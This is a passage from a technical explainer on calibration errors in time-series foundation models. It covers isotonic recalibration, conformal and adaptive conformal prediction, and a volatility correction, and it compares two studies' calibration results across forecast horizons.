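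Some coverage errors come from the data rather than the model. Solar power at night is always zero, so a perfect forecast puts all nine deciles at zero, and 100% of outcomes lie at or below the 0.1 quantile instead of 10%. Such data do not explain why the error depends on the predicted value, however. Excluding every configuration in which a single value makes up more than 5% of outcomes reduced the average difference between the error given the predicted value and the error per horizon only from 0.035 to 0.033.

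### Relabelling quantiles after training

A user can correct some of these errors without retraining the model. Isotonic recalibration measures how often outcomes really fall below each predicted quantile and changes the label of the quantile accordingly. Decker and Tresp applied it as follows:

1. They set aside the earliest 20% of the forecast windows of each series. (For series with only one window, they set aside 20% of the series.)
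2. For each of the nine levels, they counted the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile, over all series and horizons together.
3. They joined these shares into a curve from stated level to actual share. The curve never decreases, so the quantiles stay in order.
4. In later forecasts, they kept the predicted values and gave each one the level from the curve.

If 16% of past outcomes fell below the predicted 0.1 quantile, recalibration relabels that quantile as the 0.16 quantile in later forecasts. A user who wants the 0.1 quantile then has to use a lower quantile of the original forecast. Chronos-2's stated 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic covered only 77% of outcomes. The recalibrated intervals ran from the model's 0.021 quantile to its 0.975 quantile and covered 91%.

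This repair works better with a density head or a fine grid of quantiles than with nine deciles. If it relabels an overconfident model's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles as 0.16 and 0.84, a model that outputs only deciles can no longer give an 80% interval, because it has no quantiles further out.

Correcting the tails also requires measurements there. In one experiment, Decker and Tresp fitted the curve to the deciles alone and used it for the 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles of four models. The average error at those levels was 0.077 without recalibration, 0.080 with the isotonic method and 0.035 with Platt scaling. The isotonic method gives every level below 0.1 the label it found for 0.1, while Platt scaling fits a smooth two-parameter curve that can extend beyond the deciles. When they also fitted the curves at the tail levels, the isotonic method did best, with an error of 0.024.

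On the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows, isotonic recalibration reduced the pooled error by 37% on average, the error per horizon by 19% and the error given the predicted value by 15%. Models that had the same kind of error everywhere generally improved the most. The pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM 2.5, compared with 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. The error per horizon fell for 62% of all model and dataset pairs. For the largest Moirai, it fell by only 0.5%.

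The pooled error fell by 37% when Decker and Tresp calibrated on the earliest windows, and by 67% when they chose the calibration windows at random. The behaviour of the errors had evidently changed over time, and a real user has only past data to calibrate on.

### Why one correction cannot fit every horizon

In the strawberry example, the 0.9 quantile covers 96% of outcomes on the first day and 84% on the second. A higher quantile can raise the second day's coverage to 90%, but the first day's coverage stays at 96% or more. A lower quantile can reduce the first day's coverage to 90%, but the second day's stays at 84% or less. At any level, coverage on one of the two days therefore differs from 90% by at least 6 percentage points, so the average error over both days is at least 3 points.

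Decker and Tresp prove the general version. At each level, let $S^+$ be the sum of all errors at horizons with too much coverage and $S^-$ the sum at horizons with too little. A global correction moves every horizon in the same direction. If it raises coverage, the total error afterwards is at least $S^+$, and if it lowers coverage, at least $S^-$. The smaller of the two sums therefore always remains. That smaller sum is also the amount that cancels in the pooled error, which leads to the bound

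$$E_{\text{horizon}}^{\text{after}}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(E_{\text{horizon}}-E_{\text{pooled}}\big)$$

The pooled error can always fall to zero if the pooled coverage changes continuously with the level, so a user who checks only the pooled error could believe that the problem is solved. But on the hourly Seattle speeds, recalibration raised the smallest Moirai model's error per horizon on later data from 0.105 to 0.117.

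In the pollution data, the 0.1 quantile is too high when the forecast is a peak and too low when the forecast is clean air. A global correction shifts both in the same direction, so recalibration hardly changed the part of the error that depends on the predicted value.

Separate curves for each horizon, or for high and low forecasts, could correct these errors. Decker and Tresp leave such methods to later work. These methods need much more data, because 48 curves would each have only one forty-eighth of the observations. For hourly data, one curve for each part of the day might be a workable compromise.

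### Conformal prediction under changing conditions

Conformal prediction, which Achour and colleagues applied to Lag-Llama, is another way to correct calibration without changing the model. Its coverage guarantee holds only if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which time series violate this condition. Successive values depend on each other, so the first forecasts after a sudden heatwave are all likely to have large errors. The distribution can also change permanently, as when a viral video triples a website's traffic. In financial data, volatile days cluster, so intervals based on errors from a calm period are too narrow for a crisis.

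How much coverage split conformal prediction loses depends on how the data violate its assumptions. Stocker and colleagues tested it on several simulated processes with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage was very close to the target on stationary series, whose behaviour does not change over time, even though successive values were dependent. It fell to about 84% when the mean of the series shifted permanently after the calibration period.

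Adaptive conformal inference held coverage near 90% in the same test. It changes the allowed miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the allowed rate from 10% to 9.1%, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 10.1%. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of data. But the user has to learn each outcome soon after the forecast, and the guarantee again applies only to an average, this time over a long period.

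Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, show that average coverage can hide large changes over time. They ran Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on four series and calculated the coverage of 80% intervals over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts. On daily bike rentals around Washington, coverage was close to 80% overall but fell below 60% in some periods. The errors were largest in summer, when demand is highest.

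The table gives results for Chronos, one to four steps ahead. The local error is the root-mean-square difference between the coverage in each run and 80%. Even a perfect forecaster with independent hits and misses would have a local error of 0.04, because each run has only 100 forecasts.

| Series | Average coverage, original | Local error, original | Local error, adaptive conformal | Local error, volatility correction |
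|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 79.6% | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| Colorado River flow | 82.2% | 0.089 | 0.192 | 0.062 |
| New York electricity demand | 76.2% | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.057 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, Pasadena | 79.8% | 0.080 | 0.157 | 0.064 |

Adaptive conformal inference brought average coverage within half a percentage point of 80% on all four series, but it made local coverage worse. This is probably because it sets the interval width from past errors and discards the model's estimate of each forecast's uncertainty.

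Cho and Matteson's volatility correction keeps that estimate. It divides each past error by the scale that the model predicted and fits a GARCH model to the resulting ratios $e_t$:

$$s_t^2=\omega+a\,e_{t-1}^2+b\,s_{t-1}^2$$

The next interval's width is the product of the predicted scale, $s_t$ and a quantile of a standard normal or Student's t distribution. A large miss widens the next interval in proportion to the size of the miss, whereas adaptive conformal inference uses only the fact that a miss occurred. The correction thus adds a location, a scale and a tail shape to models that no longer predict a density. Its advantage shrinks at longer horizons for 95% intervals, because GARCH forecasts soon return to average volatility and the assumed tail shape matters more.

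### The 2025 verdict and the 2026 numbers

Decker and Tresp conclude that miscalibration is widespread in current foundation models. A year earlier, Adler and colleagues had called such models well calibrated. Both studies tested TiRex and the base version of Chronos-Bolt, and the pooled errors are very similar.

| Model | Average over six datasets, 2025 | Same, without patents | Average over 55 configurations, 2026 |
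|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.051 |
| TiRex | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.050 |

The two studies' measurements therefore agree more closely than their conclusions. Adler and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on the five datasets other than patents and on the comparison with ARIMA and N-BEATS, while Decker and Tresp compared foundation models only with one another. A model can be better calibrated than ARIMA and still have large errors at particular hours.

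The choice of models matters as well. Chronos-T5 and Sundial, which had the largest errors in 2026, were not in the 2025 study.

The favourable verdict fits short forecasts best. Adler and colleagues found that calibration generally got worse further ahead, although it stayed close to or below 0.05 at 64 steps on reviews, shop sales and crime. Decker and Tresp examined much longer forecasts on 21 configurations:

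| Average forecast length | Pooled | Per horizon | Worst horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 steps | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.130 |
| 491 steps | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| 737 steps | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.297 |

The worst-horizon error is a maximum over all forecast steps, so it would grow somewhat with length even if calibration did not change. The other two errors do not have this bias, and both nearly doubled.
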